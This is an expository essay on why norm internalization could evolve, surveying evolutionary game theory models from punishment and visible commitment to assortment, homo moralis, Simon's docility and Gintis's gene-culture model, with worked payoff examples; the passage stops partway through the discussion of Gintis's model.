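# Why norm internalization evolved, according to evolutionary game theory

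## What internalization is and why its evolution is a puzzle

Norm internalization happens when a person comes to value following a social norm for its own sake, so that compliance no longer depends on reward or punishment. Someone who has internalized a norm against stealing doesn't steal even when nobody could find out, and feels guilty after a lapse. Sociologists have long used the idea to explain why societies hold together. Evolutionary game theorists study how traits spread when the success of each trait depends on what everybody else is doing. They ask why the tendency to internalize norms has not died out, since it puts people at a disadvantage that those without it avoid.

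### Two ways of following a norm

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that the members of a group share and back with approval, disapproval or punishment. A behaviour can be common without being a norm. *Social Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to. Norms also differ from conventions, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate. It is in a person's immediate interest to follow a convention once everyone else does, but everyone else's compliance with a norm of cooperation may be just what makes cheating attractive.

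Researchers distinguish descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what people think others ought to do. In *Modelling social norms*, Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024) add personal norms, which are what individuals believe they themselves ought to do. A personal norm can develop from a social norm that a person has internalized.

Consider a farm stall with a tray of eggs, a price and a tin for the money. On market day the farmer stands behind it and every customer pays. On a wet Tuesday the farmer is away and the road is empty. A customer who complies instrumentally, that is, only when compliance serves some other goal such as keeping a good name, pays on market day and takes the eggs for nothing on Tuesday. A customer who has internalized the norm pays on both days. Watching the two on market day would tell an observer nothing about which is which.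 (Tuesday's evidence is imperfect too, since people sometimes pay from habit or because they suspect a camera.)

The sociologist Talcott Parsons gave the classic account of internalization in the mid-twentieth century. In his account, children absorb the norms of those around them until conformity becomes a need of their own, and guilt or shame enforces the norms in place of outside penalties. Later definitions keep this core idea. In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017), acting on an internalized norm is an end in itself.

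Parsons's account does badly as a theory of all norm-following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research in which beliefs about honesty, which people usually acquire in childhood, often failed to correlate with honest behaviour. It also notes that new norms can form quickly among strangers. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* (Kish Bar-On and Lamm 2023) discusses the internalization account alongside a rival, social identity theory, which holds that people conform to confirm their standing as members of a group and readily change their norms when they change groups. These are good reasons to doubt that internalization explains most compliance, but its evolution still needs explaining if some people sometimes follow norms because they have internalized them.

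### What people want and what selection counts

Material payoff, fitness and utility are easy to confuse. Material payoff, written π, is what an action brings the actor in resources, before any inner satisfaction or guilt. Fitness is the expected number of descendants or copies that a type leaves. A utility function describes what an individual acts to maximize. The customer who pays on Tuesday has a lower π than the one who does not, and probably a very slightly lower fitness. But his utility is higher than if he had walked off with the eggs, because for him the guilt would be worse than paying the price.

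Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms*, write utility as a weighted average of material payoff and the psychological benefit of adhering to norms. In a stripped-down version,

U = (1 − w)π + wN,

where N is 1 if the person complies and 0 otherwise, and w is the internalization weight, running from 0 (indifferent to norms) to 1 (indifferent to material payoff). If compliance costs c in resources, the person complies whenever w is greater than (1 − w)c, or equivalently whenever w > c/(1 + c). A norm that costs 0.5 to follow needs a weight above one third. Internalization in this sense comes in degrees, and a person may keep the cheap norms and break the expensive ones.

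A single weight on following a norm combines several motives. In *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024) separate them by subtracting four penalties from material payoff: for departing from one's personal norm, for doing what one believes peers disapprove of, for differing from what peers do, and for disobeying an authority. The first is closest to internalization because it doesn't depend on beliefs about what others do or think.

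Only actions affect survival, so it is not obvious why selection would shape what people want. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, starts from the large number of different interactions in a human life. Standard evolutionary game theory assumes that each individual is programmed with a strategy, which would require a ready-made response to every one of them. If people instead understand their situation and choose according to their preferences, then they inherit preferences, and selection affects behaviour only through those preferences. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach. Preferences produce choices, choices produce material payoffs, and those payoffs determine which preferences become more common. Guilt or a warm glow therefore matters to selection only through the actions it causes.

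In the model by Zimmaro and colleagues, however, individuals tend to copy those with higher total utility, which includes the satisfaction they get from norms. In one set of simulations, material payoff could never exceed 0.5, while norm utility could reach 1. If the weight people put on norms could evolve with those values, people who cared about norms would start with an advantage unrelated to resources. The model may fairly describe a society in which people imitate those who are contented, but it cannot be used to explain how internalization survives when it leaves people with fewer resources, which is the harder question.

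### A public good and the cost of policing it

Most of the models use some version of the public goods game. Ten people each decide whether to contribute to a common project. A contributor gives up 1 unit and creates 3 units of benefit, which all ten share equally, so the contributor gets back 0.3 and loses 0.7 net, whatever the other nine do. The group does best when everyone contributes, which leaves each person with 2, compared with nothing if nobody does. But each member does better by not contributing. A single free rider among nine contributors ends up with 2.7, while each of the nine gets 1.7.

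By the formula above, someone in this game contributes without any outside pressure only if w exceeds 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41.

Now suppose some members can punish. After the contributions are in, each punisher fines every free rider 0.25, and the fines add up, as in the model in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010). One punisher reduces the net loss from contributing from 0.70 to 0.45, and a second reduces it to 0.20. With three, a free rider pays 0.75 in fines to save 0.70, so contributing leaves a person 0.05 better off, and even someone with no interest in norms will do it. Fines and internalization can also work together when neither is enough alone. With two punishers, contributing still loses 0.20, but a weight just above 0.17 is now enough to make a person contribute.

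But punishment is hard to start, because punishing also takes effort or risks retaliation. Suppose that each fine lowers the punisher's own payoff by 0.1. In a group with nine free riders, a lone punisher who contributes and fines all nine finishes on −1.6. The free riders finish on 0.05 each and have no reason to change, since the fine of 0.25 is much less than the 0.70 they would lose by contributing.

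Punishment is also hard to sustain. If one of four punishers in a group stops, the remaining three still make contributing worthwhile. The one who stops saves 0.1 for every free rider the others fine and still benefits from the contributions that the fines secure. Deterrence benefits everyone in the group, including those who don't punish, so punishing is itself a public good. Theorists call people who contribute but leave the punishing to others second-order free riders. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how they gradually displace punishers, until too few punishers remain to protect the group from ordinary free riders.

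The one exception is a group with exactly three punishers. If one quits, the fines fall to 0.50 and the self-interested members stop contributing, so the quitter could lose far more than they save by not fining anyone. But groups that form by chance will often have more or fewer than three punishers, and then an individual punisher gains nothing by continuing to punish.

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed "meta-norms", under which people also punish those who fail to punish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this only moves the problem up a level, because somebody must now make the sacrifice of upholding the meta-norm. Sigmund and colleagues add that when everyone contributes, there is nobody to fine, so punishers behave and earn the same as second-order free riders, who contribute but do not punish. The number of second-order free riders can then drift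 upwards until free riding is advantageous again. In their model, where a contribution benefits only the other members of the group, free riders took over in the long run whenever participation was compulsory, even though punishment was available. Punishers prevailed when people could opt out of the project and live on a modest fixed income.

People may punish because they have internalized a norm of punishing, but a desire to punish even when it leaves them worse off needs an evolutionary explanation just as much as a desire to contribute does.

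### How a rare type spreads

Whether a motive can last depends on how it fares against alternatives that start out rare. A type invades a population if it has higher fitness than the residents while it is rare. A type is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade a population made up almost entirely of that type. Let F(x, y) be the fitness of type x when it meets type y. Then x is stable against y if F(x, x) > F(y, x), or if those two are equal and F(x, y) > F(y, y). The second condition is needed because a newcomer that does as well as residents against residents can still multiply by luck, unless it does worse than residents against other newcomers.

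This definition gives no account of how numbers change from one generation to the next. For that, theorists use the replicator dynamic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives in *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002). The share p of a type in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its own fitness and divided by the average fitness of the population:

p′ = p × F / F̄.

Types that earn more than average become more common, and the rest become less common. In the public goods game without punishment, and with groups that form at random, contributors always earn 0.7 less than free riders on average. The share of contributors therefore falls towards zero from any starting point below 100 per cent, even though the whole population gets poorer as it falls.

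The same equation also describes cultural evolution, in which people copy the habits of the prosperous and "fitness" counts imitators instead of children. Many models of internalization combine genetic and cultural evolution. In this gene-culture coevolution, inherited dispositions affect which behaviours people learn, and the behaviours that are common affect which dispositions leave more descendants. For example, *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* simulates people who live in groups of sixteen and face more than forty rounds of collective action in a lifetime. Culture shapes their conduct during their lives, while their susceptibility to norms evolves genetically over the generations.

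### The puzzle

In the public goods game with three punishers in every group, internalizers always contribute, while instrumental compliers contribute only when someone is watching. The two types earn the same when observed. If one round in ten goes unobserved, the internalizer gives up 0.7 in that round and the instrumental complier does not, an average difference of 0.07 per round. This small difference compounds over generations. If the instrumental complier's fitness is 10 and the internalizer's is 9.93, the ratio of internalizers to instrumental compliers halves about every hundred generations. A few instrumental compliers can therefore invade a population of internalizers, but not vice versa. Stronger guilt doesn't change this, since it only makes internalizers more certain to contribute.

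An agent that complies with a norm only when compliance benefits it seems bound to do at least as well as one that always complies, since it does equally well when compliance is beneficial and better when it isn't. Alger reports a theorem that supports this. In a large population where individuals meet at random and cannot see one another's preferences, those who maximize their own fitness resist invasion by any rare type that would act differently, given some mild mathematical conditions. Selection does not remove people who love a norm they would have benefited from following anyway, because they act no differently from fitness maximizers. The puzzle is why people internalize norms that sometimes require a real sacrifice.

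Anyone explaining internalization has to identify which part of this argument fails for humans, or do without an evolved disposition. If other people can see what someone values, or if people who share a value meet more often than they would by chance, an unselfish motive can bring its holder better partners, which can make up for what the holder gives up. Another proposal is that humans evolved goals that culture can reprogram because most of the goals culture supplies are useful to the person who adopts them, and that this same capacity lets people acquire altruistic norms that put them at a disadvantage. In models based on punishment, people who want to comply, and perhaps also want to punish, have an advantage in groups where free riders can expect fines. In accounts based on conformity, a tendency to copy the majority evolves first because it is an easy way to learn, and norm-following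 develops out of it. Some accounts need no evolved capacity to internalize, because ordinary learning, habit or well-designed institutions could lead people to pay for the eggs on Tuesday.

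## Motives that pay because others can see them or share them

The theorem that selection favours fitness maximizers holds only if people meet at random and cannot see one another's preferences. But people often have a fair idea whom they can trust, and they deal mostly with relatives, neighbours and friends. Either fact can overturn the result.

### Selection at one remove

The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992, according to *Partner Choice and Morality* (Wang and Wu, 2023). Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt place it between pure rational-choice explanations, which don't include selection, and direct evolutionary explanations, in which individuals don't choose.

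In most of these models, individuals meet in pairs, and each picks the action that maximizes their own utility given what they expect the partner to do. Modellers usually suppose that the pair reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could raise their own utility by changing their action alone. The material payoffs from that equilibrium then determine which preferences spread, and the next generation plays with the new mix of preferences. Actions settle much faster than preferences change, so individuals always do the best they can according to their current preferences, even while selection is removing some of them.

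A one-shot prisoner's dilemma shows what the approach can and cannot explain. Two people each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. A person who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting brings 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so an egoist, whose utility is just the payoff π, always defects. An internalizer puts a weight w on a norm of cooperation. Cooperating can mean giving up as much as 2, so the internalizer always cooperates only if w is above two thirds.

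### A conscience that others can read

Suppose the farmer with the egg stall wants to hire someone to run it on the days he is away, with nobody to check the takings. A self-interested applicant would promise to be honest, but the farmer couldn't rely on that promise, because once alone the applicant would do better by pocketing the money. An applicant who would feel dreadful about stealing can make the same promise and keep it. If the farmer can tell the two apart, he hires the one with the conscience, who gives up the chance to steal but earns a wage.

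The economist Robert Frank argues in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that moral emotions commit people to conduct that would otherwise be against their interest, and that this commitment benefits them because others can detect it. Alger and Weibull (2013) note in *Homo Moralis* that Thomas Schelling had made the general point in 1960 that being bound to behaviour that looks like a mistake can help a person.

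Frank's argument directly addresses why someone would stay honest on an unwatched road. The farmer hires a person for their disposition, which remains when nobody is looking. Someone whose conscience worked only when others were watching would save some money, but a farmer who could recognize this would hire someone else. The disposition that leads to losses in private is therefore also what gets a person chosen as a partner.

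In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that everyone can see everyone else's motives at no cost. The internalizers' norm requires them to cooperate with anyone who shares it and lets them defect on anyone who doesn't. Let p be the share of internalizers in the population. An internalizer meets another with probability p and earns 3, and otherwise meets an egoist and earns 1, which gives an average of

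3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p.

Nobody cooperates with an egoist, so egoists earn 1 whomever they meet. Internalizers earn more than egoists at every frequency above zero. A lone internalizer earns the same as an egoist, but internalizers start to spread as soon as there are two who sometimes meet.

The result depends on the norm being conditional, meaning that people use what they see of others' motives to decide whom to cooperate with. If internalizers cooperated with everybody, egoists would exploit them whether or not anyone could see their motives.

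Many visible motives besides a conscience can also benefit the people who have them. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, showed that in almost every game, and for almost any way of distorting a player's payoffs, some amount of the distortion benefits that player. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* explains that someone who is already doing the best they can loses very little by a small departure from it, while others may respond in ways that bring a substantial gain. For example, when a manager is known to care about sales as well as profits, rival firms produce less because they expect the manager's firm to produce more.

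This generality is a problem for explaining norms, because spite can also be an advantage if others know about it and give way. Visibility explains why selection might leave people with motives that differ from material payoff, but not why those motives would so often be cooperative.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, raise a different difficulty with indirect models, which typically require people to play an equilibrium of the game as their own utility functions describe it. This excludes rivals who have no unselfish preferences and just follow a suitable rule of conduct. When modellers include such rivals, findings in favour of unselfish preferences can fail. The paper replies that complexity itself lowers a strategy's fitness. Somebody who faces many kinds of situation may therefore do better with one unselfish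 motive than with a separate rule for every game.

### Fakes

If having a conscience helps people get hired, an egoist benefits from appearing to have one. An egoist who could blush, hesitate and look distressed at the right moments would gain the benefits of being trusted and still keep the gains from cheating.

Missed recognitions are not the trouble. If two internalizers recognize each other only one time in ten, and defect whenever they are unsure, they earn 1 + 0.2p, which is still more than 1. The damage comes from being taken in. Suppose internalizers always recognize each other, but an egoist passes for an internalizer with probability m. An internalizer now earns 3 from a fellow internalizer, 0 from an egoist who passes, and 1 from an egoist who doesn't:

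3p + (1 − p)(1 − m).

An egoist earns 5 from each internalizer they fool and 1 from everyone else, which comes to 1 + 4mp. Internalizers are ahead only if

p > m/(2 − 3m).

When egoists pass as internalizers one time in ten, internalizers must make up about 6 per cent of the population before they do better than egoists. That threshold rises to 20 per cent when egoists pass one time in four, and to half when they pass four times in ten. If egoists pass half the time or more, internalizers do worse however common they are. An established population of internalizers can therefore withstand a good deal of fraud, but even a little fraud stops internalizers from spreading when they are very rare, unless they start out living close enough together to meet one another more often than they would by chance.

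Nothing in this arithmetic keeps m low. Egoists do better when they fake more convincingly, and internalizers do better when they detect fakes more reliably, so the outcome depends on which skill improves faster. Frank replied that some signs of emotion are hard to produce at will. He also expected honest and dishonest people to coexist, because checking on partners takes effort. Suppose a check always works and lowers the checker's payoff by 0.2. It spares an internalizer a loss of 1 whenever the partner is an egoist, so checking is worthwhile as long as more than a fifth of the population are egoists. If internalizers rise above 80 per cent, they stop checking, and egoists get 5 from nearly everyone they meet. Egoists then become more common until checking is worthwhile again. On this reasoning, there will always be some people without a conscience who exploit the majority who have one.

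Rosenstock and O'Connor, in *When it's Good to Feel Bad*, tested a version of the argument for guilt. They note that guilt, unlike some emotions, has no standard facial expression or posture, and conclude that people can sometimes fake it. Their model adds a payoff penalty for apologizing. Pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. After each round the game continues with a fixed probability, and players occasionally make the wrong move by accident.

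People who play "grim trigger" cooperate until their partner defects and then defect for good, so a single accidental defection ends a good partnership. Guilt-prone players do the same, except that they give up some of their payoff to apologize after defecting, and they go back to cooperating with anyone who apologizes. Fakers always defect and always apologize, and their apologies succeed with some fixed probability.

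Even if an apology is equally burdensome to both, a guilty person gains more from it than a faker does, because the guilty person returns to a long cooperative relationship while the faker gets one more round of exploitation and must then apologize again. As a rough calculation that leaves out accidents, suppose the game lasts twenty rounds on average. Two guilt-prone partners earn about 40 points each. A faker whose apologies work 95 per cent of the time can exploit a partner for about ten of the twenty rounds and earns about 40.5 points before any deduction for apologizing, so losing a few hundredths of a point per apology is enough to make faking less profitable than guilt. If apologies always worked, the faker would earn 60 points before deductions, and each apology would have to take away more than 1 point.

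Rosenstock and O'Connor then simulated 10,000 populations for each setting, starting from random mixes of strategies, to see how often guilt would evolve. When fake apologies worked 95 per cent of the time, guilt-proneness evolved most often with an apology cost of 0.4. At 90 per cent, the best cost was 0.2. Below that, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve, because guilt-prone players incurred it too. Guilt also evolved more often when partnerships lasted longer. But unconditional defection was stable at every setting, so a population that starts with too few guilt-prone members ends up with none.

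The model supports the claim that guilt can survive imperfect lie detection. Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge that it does not explain why the same individuals should both apologize after a lapse and forgive those who apologize. They also describe guilt by the behaviour it causes, so anything else that produced the same behaviour would do as well in the simulations. The guilt in the model follows an offence that the partner has seen, so it does not by itself get anyone to pay for the eggs. That would require the guilt that mends a friendship to also stop a person from stealing unobserved, which seems plausible for humans but is an extra assumption.

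### When nobody can see

With hidden motives, internalizers have no way of picking each other out. Güth and Hartmut Kliemt showed in 1998 that conditional cooperators cannot survive in that case, since they have nothing to make their cooperation conditional on. Suppose instead that internalizers cooperate with everyone. They earn 3 when they meet each other and nothing from egoists, so their average is 3p. Egoists earn 5 from internalizers and 1 from each other:

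5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

Egoists lead by 1 + p, so they are ahead however common internalizers are. Their lead grows as internalizers become more common, because there are more people to exploit.

Economists have proved that little of this depends on the prisoner's dilemma. *Nash equilibrium and the evolution of preferences* (Ely and Yilankaya, 2001) models a population whose members meet at random to play a game for payoffs in fitness. Players choose the best action by their own preferences, which need not match those payoffs, and they cannot see their partners' preferences. Selection acts only on the fitness that their actions bring. The overall pattern of play must then be a Nash equilibrium of the game as measured in fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means everyone defects.

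The theorem restricts people's behavior but only loosely restricts their motives. People could have scruples, for example, as long as these were too weak to change any of their choices.

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, ask which preferences will last, assuming only that types with higher material payoffs grow faster and that people interact within subgroups. If preferences are hidden and there are many subgroups, preferences for one's own material payoff are locally stable in essentially any standard environment, meaning that other types die out if they start out rare. In a large set of environments, these preferences are also globally stable, meaning that they take over from other starting mixes. The number of subgroups matters because when there are many, people remain very unsure whom they are grouped with.

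Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied the effect of varying how visible preferences are. Their players are paired uniformly at random to play a game with a finite number of actions. Wang and Wu report that when preferences are fully visible, behaviour tends to become efficient, meaning that it gives people the highest payoff they could get if they all behaved alike. When preferences are completely hidden, selfishness is stable. Any chance of seeing a partner's preferences, however small, preserves some of the tendency towards efficiency.

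The last result seems to strongly support Frank, but it assumes a convenient kind of partial visibility. A player either sees the partner's true preferences or sees nothing. Players may therefore fail to recognize an internalizer, which internalizers can tolerate, but they are never fooled by someone faking an internalizer's preferences.

### When like meets like

Hidden motives can still pay if people who share them meet unusually often. Let σ, the assortment, be the extra probability beyond chance that an individual interacts with their own type. An internalizer who cooperates with everyone now meets another internalizer with probability σ + (1 − σ)p, and an egoist meets an internalizer with probability (1 − σ)p. The internalizer's average payoff is

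3[σ + (1 − σ)p],

and the egoist's is

1 + 4(1 − σ)p.

When internalizers are very rare, p is close to zero. Internalizers then get 3σ and egoists get 1, so internalizers can invade if σ is above 1/3. When almost everyone is an internalizer, p is close to 1 and the payoffs are 3 and 5 − 4σ, so internalizers resist egoists if σ is above 1/2. Between the two thresholds, each type can invade the other, and the population settles at a mixture in which the share of internalizers is (3σ − 1)/(1 − σ), or one third when σ is 0.4.

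This works even if internalizers can't recognize cooperators. They don't know whether a given partner will cooperate, but they do well on average because their partners tend to be cooperative.

Alger and Weibull turned this observation into a theorem about preferences. They let selection act on a very wide range of utility functions, including selfish, altruistic, spiteful and inequality-averse ones, and asked which would last when preferences are private and σ can take any value from 0 to 1. The answer has the form

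U(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

Here x is one's own action, y is the partner's, and π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y. The second term, π(x, x), is the payoff one would get if the partner did the same as oneself. A person with this utility function is called *homo moralis*, and κ is their degree of morality. Someone with κ = 0 is an ordinary egoist, while someone with κ = 1 ignores what the partner is doing and picks the action that would be best if both chose it. Selection favours *homo moralis* with κ equal to σ.

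The reason takes only a few lines. Suppose that all residents play x and that a rare newcomer plays y. The newcomer meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and a fellow newcomer with probability σ, so newcomers earn

(1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y)

on average, while residents almost always meet each other and earn π(x, x). The newcomers' expression is the utility that *homo moralis* with κ = σ would get by playing y against x. Residents with that utility function have already chosen the action that makes it as large as possible. Any newcomer who does something different is therefore choosing something worse, in material terms, than what the residents do.

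The theorem assumes that *homo moralis* has a single best response to residents' behavior, and it shows only that residents can resist types that would act differently. Types that act the same way earn the same payoff and can drift in. The converse assumes a wide supply of mutants, including one committed to each possible action. Selection then removes any preference that leads its holders to one settled way of behaving, if *homo moralis* with κ = σ would behave differently.

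The formula reproduces the thresholds in the example. Against a defector, cooperating gives *homo moralis* a utility of 3κ and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is better if κ is above 1/3. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, so cooperating is better if κ is above 1/2.

The thresholds change when people can cooperate some of the time, as Alger and Weibull allow. Their result for the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs is that *homo moralis* always defects if κ is at most 1/4, always cooperates if κ is at least 2/3, and otherwise cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ). Someone who occasionally cooperates among defectors loses 1 each time and leaves the partner 4 better off. The partner is of the same kind with probability σ, so occasional cooperation is advantageous if 4σ is more than 1. Among cooperators, someone who occasionally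 defects gains 2 each time and leaves the partner 3 worse off, which is advantageous unless 3σ is more than 2. At σ = 0.6, people who always cooperate can hold out against complete egoists but not against people who cooperate most of the time. The stable behaviour is to cooperate in seven encounters out of eight.

Egoists do relatively well in the prisoner's dilemma, where they survive until σ reaches 1/4. Alger and Weibull show that any positive σ is enough to undermine pure selfishness when people can vary their effort by small amounts, with diminishing returns, and each person's payoff depends on what the other does. When the other person's action doesn't affect one's payoff, selfishness does as well as any other motive at every σ.

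### Where the assortment comes from

The result is only as strong as the case for σ being well above zero. Between siblings, σ is 1/2 when the trait is inherited and rare. Alger and Weibull point out that the same calculation applies to traits that parents teach their children. They argue that zero is the odd value to assume, because it would require no connection at all between the people someone acquires a trait from and the people they deal with. For example, villagers who learn manners from their neighbours and then trade with them are more likely than chance to deal with people who share those manners, even if none of them are related.

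Alger and colleagues trace the assortment in human prehistory to how people formed groups and moved between them, which kept those with recent common ancestors interacting. (Erol Akçay and Jeremy Van Cleve use a similar group structure to model guilt as self-inflicted punishment.) Among copies of one AI model that dealt only with each other, σ would be close to 1. For two strangers in a city it may be very small, and then the theorem supports only kindnesses in which the giver loses far less than the recipient gains. Giving up 1 so that a partner gains 20 requires a σ above 0.05, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma above, where the gain is only 4, even occasional cooperation requires 0.25.

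Alger and Weibull fix in advance how individuals are matched, and they leave out both partner choice and mimicry. But people do choose partners. Wang and Wu mention the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who often settle a quarrel by leaving the camp. In Wang and Wu's model, individuals can leave a partner for someone else whenever both members of the new pair would prefer it, so an individual's preferences affect whom they deal with as well as what they do.

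People with the preferences that win in this model want their pair to have the highest total material payoff, and they want to be paired with others who share the preference. A mild taste for one's own kind is enough when motives are visible, but generally not when they are hidden. In that case, holders must get satisfaction only from partners of their own type, which Wang and Wu call parochialism. Someone with the milder taste may stay in a disappointing match because they can't see other people's types and fear getting a worse partner. A parochial person gets nothing from a mismatch, so they have no reason to stay. As people keep leaving such matches, their moves reveal their types, and parochial cooperators end up together.

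So hidden motives need not favour egoists if people can sort themselves by changing partners. This result depends mainly on the assumption that people lose nothing by changing partners and can keep doing so until no pair wants to move. Where leaving is slow or involves losses, a deceived cooperator may lose a lot before the sorting is done. The resulting morality is also narrow, because people are obliged to do a great deal for their own kind but get no satisfaction from dealing with anyone else.

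Networks can produce some of the same sorting without anyone choosing it. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) simulates agents who defect at first in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, lose some payoff when they feel guilty, and may then start to cooperate. Some feel guilty only if their partner does too, and lose more payoff to find out. Others feel guilty regardless. When everybody can meet everybody, defectors who feel no guilt exploit those who feel guilty regardless. On a network where agents deal only with their neighbours, guilty agents form clusters. Defectors reach only the edges of these clusters, so even guilt that ignores the partner's feelings can last.

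### A moral rule and a local norm

*Homo moralis* looks much like a person who has internalized a norm. The second term of the utility function corresponds to the question a parent asks a child who has taken an egg, "What if everybody did that?" Its influence doesn't depend on who is watching, what the partner does or any penalty. Like the internalization weight w, κ comes in degrees. Alger and Weibull compare the motive to Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on a rule one could will everyone to follow.

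*Homo moralis* works out what is right from the material consequences, whereas someone who has internalized a norm takes it from the group. Suppose two people each choose between two methods of working. If both use the better method they get 3 each, if both use the worse they get 1 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. In a village where everyone uses the worse method, someone who has internalized the local norm uses it too. So does an altruist, because switching alone would hurt both partners. *Homo moralis* compares 1 for staying with 3κ for switching, and switches if κ is above 1/3, although this leaves both partners with nothing.

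In *Norms and norm change*, Alger (2025) builds a theory of personal norms on this motive. Earlier models took a person's idea of the right thing to do as given. In hers, people work it out by asking which action would benefit them most if everyone took it, and going against it lowers their utility in proportion to how much they would lose if everyone did the same. They also care whether they give up more or less than others do.

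In the public goods game with ten players, where contributing 1 returns 0.3 to everybody, each person ends up with 2 if everyone contributes, so contributing is everyone's personal norm. Let γ be the weight on that norm, α the dislike of sacrificing more than others and β the dislike of sacrificing less. Someone who expects nobody else to contribute will still do so if 2γ is more than 0.7 + α. Someone who expects everyone else to contribute will do so if 2γ + β is more than 0.7. With γ at 0.3 and both α and β at 0.2, a person contributes only if they expect more than three quarters of the others to contribute. A group of such people can therefore agree that everyone ought to contribute while nobody does, because each expects too few others to contribute.

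If the return on each contribution falls to 0.05, everyone would lose 0.5 if all contributed, and the personal norm becomes not contributing. Alger treats practices such as female genital mutilation as similar cases, in which an action harms those who take it and everyone would be materially better off if nobody did. The Kantian motive always discourages such actions. In her model, people take them only if they sufficiently dislike being better off than those who already have.

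She holds preferences fixed and studies how behaviour changes, so the evolutionary support for the Kantian part comes from the earlier theorems on assortment, which explain why people might come to value a rule that would benefit them if everybody kept it. But Gavrilets and colleagues describe models in which harmful norms last for a long time because people conform and are mistaken about what others think. People also feel guilty about breaking rules on food or dress that no calculation of material payoffs would produce.

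## Goals that culture can rewrite, with altruism carried along

People mostly learn from parents, neighbours and teachers which foods are forbidden and which ways of dressing are indecent, along with rules about washing, saving and telling the truth. Some theorists think internalization evolved because being ready to learn such rules is useful on the whole, even though some of them benefit only others.

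### Docility and its tax

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon set out the argument in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990). He called the readiness to be taught "docility". Humans need years of care, and even adults depend on other people's consent for food and shelter. Docile people therefore gain both from the skills they learn and from the help others give to those who behave properly. But people can check only a little of what they learn. Most people who avoid hot stoves have never touched one, and most who cut down on cholesterol have not read the medical evidence.

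Suppose docile people have d more children than others on average because of what they have learned. Their society also teaches them some altruistic behaviour, which leaves each of them with c fewer children and gives b extra children to members of the population at random. Let p be the share of docile people and X the number of children anyone would have otherwise. A docile person then has

X + d − c + bp

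children, and anyone else has X + bp. Everybody benefits equally from the altruism, so docile people are ahead by d − c. They become more common as long as altruism takes less from them than the rest of their education brings in. Simon compares the altruism to a tax on the benefits of docility.

He also asks how heavy the tax should be. Suppose that someone who gives up c children adds √c children to the population. Average fitness is then highest when c is 0.25, whatever the share of docile people. But for docile people to multiply as fast as possible, c has to start much lower and can rise as they become more common, from 0.0025 when they are a tenth of the population to 0.0625 when they are half.

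Altruism here means behavior that leaves a person with fewer children, so a millionaire who gives away a fortune may not count as an altruist. Voting barely counts, because one ballot almost never changes an election and a society that teaches people to vote anyway slightly lowers each person's fitness.

In Simon's view, docile people can't easily avoid the tax because they often can't tell which of the things they learn are good for them. Checking every piece of advice before accepting it would also remove much of the benefit of docility. Even when people recognize a sacrifice, guilt and shame push them to make it. The customer at the egg stall would pay on the empty road because they learned honesty as a child along with everything else.

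### A gene for internalizing

Simon's model leaves out families and genes. The economist Herbert Gintis includes both in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (2003), and he published the same framework in an economics journal as *The genetic side of gene-culture coevolution* (2004). He supposes that a single gene with two variants, or alleles, controls the capacity to internalize norms. Everyone has two copies of the gene, one from each parent. A person needs only one copy of allele a to be able to internalize norms, so only people with two copies of b cannot.

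The capacity takes up mental and physical resources, so it multiplies a carrier's fitness by 1 − u. A carrier can learn a useful norm, C, which multiplies fitness by 1 + t. Gintis has in mind norms of hygiene, hard work, planning for the future and controlling one's emotions. If u is 0.05 and t is 0.3, the fitnesses are:

| Type | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Carrier with the useful norm | 0.95 × 1.3 = 1.235 |
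| Carrier without it | 0.95 |
| Person without the allele | 1 |

Why don't people without the allele just behave as the norm requires? They would then have the 1.3 without losing the 5 per cent. The same reasoning made internalization puzzling in the first place.

Gintis replies that people pursue goals shaped by selection rather than trying to maximize their fitness, and that those goals fit the surroundings in which they evolved. Culture then changed human surroundings much faster than genes could follow. Our taste for sweet food, for example, persists even when we know that sugar is bad for us. Similarly, someone with only inherited goals may not care enough about next winter to store grain, even though they could copy a neighbour who does. Internalization lets teaching change what a person wants within one lifetime.

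Copying successful people doesn't solve the problem either, because people judge success by what they themselves want, which may not be what leaves the most descendants. Sociopaths, whose capacity to internalize norms is weak or missing, often imitate helpfulness and empathy, according to Gintis, but only while it suits them.

The theorem that selection favours fitness maximizers doesn't apply here, because the population contains none. An instrumental complier in this model skilfully pursues out-of-date goals.

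### Why a useful norm may never get started

With these numbers the model has two stable states, one where everyone carries allele a and holds the useful norm, and one where nobody has the allele or the norm. Gintis shows that the normless state is stable whenever (1 + t)(1 − u) is less than 2, and here the product is 1.235.

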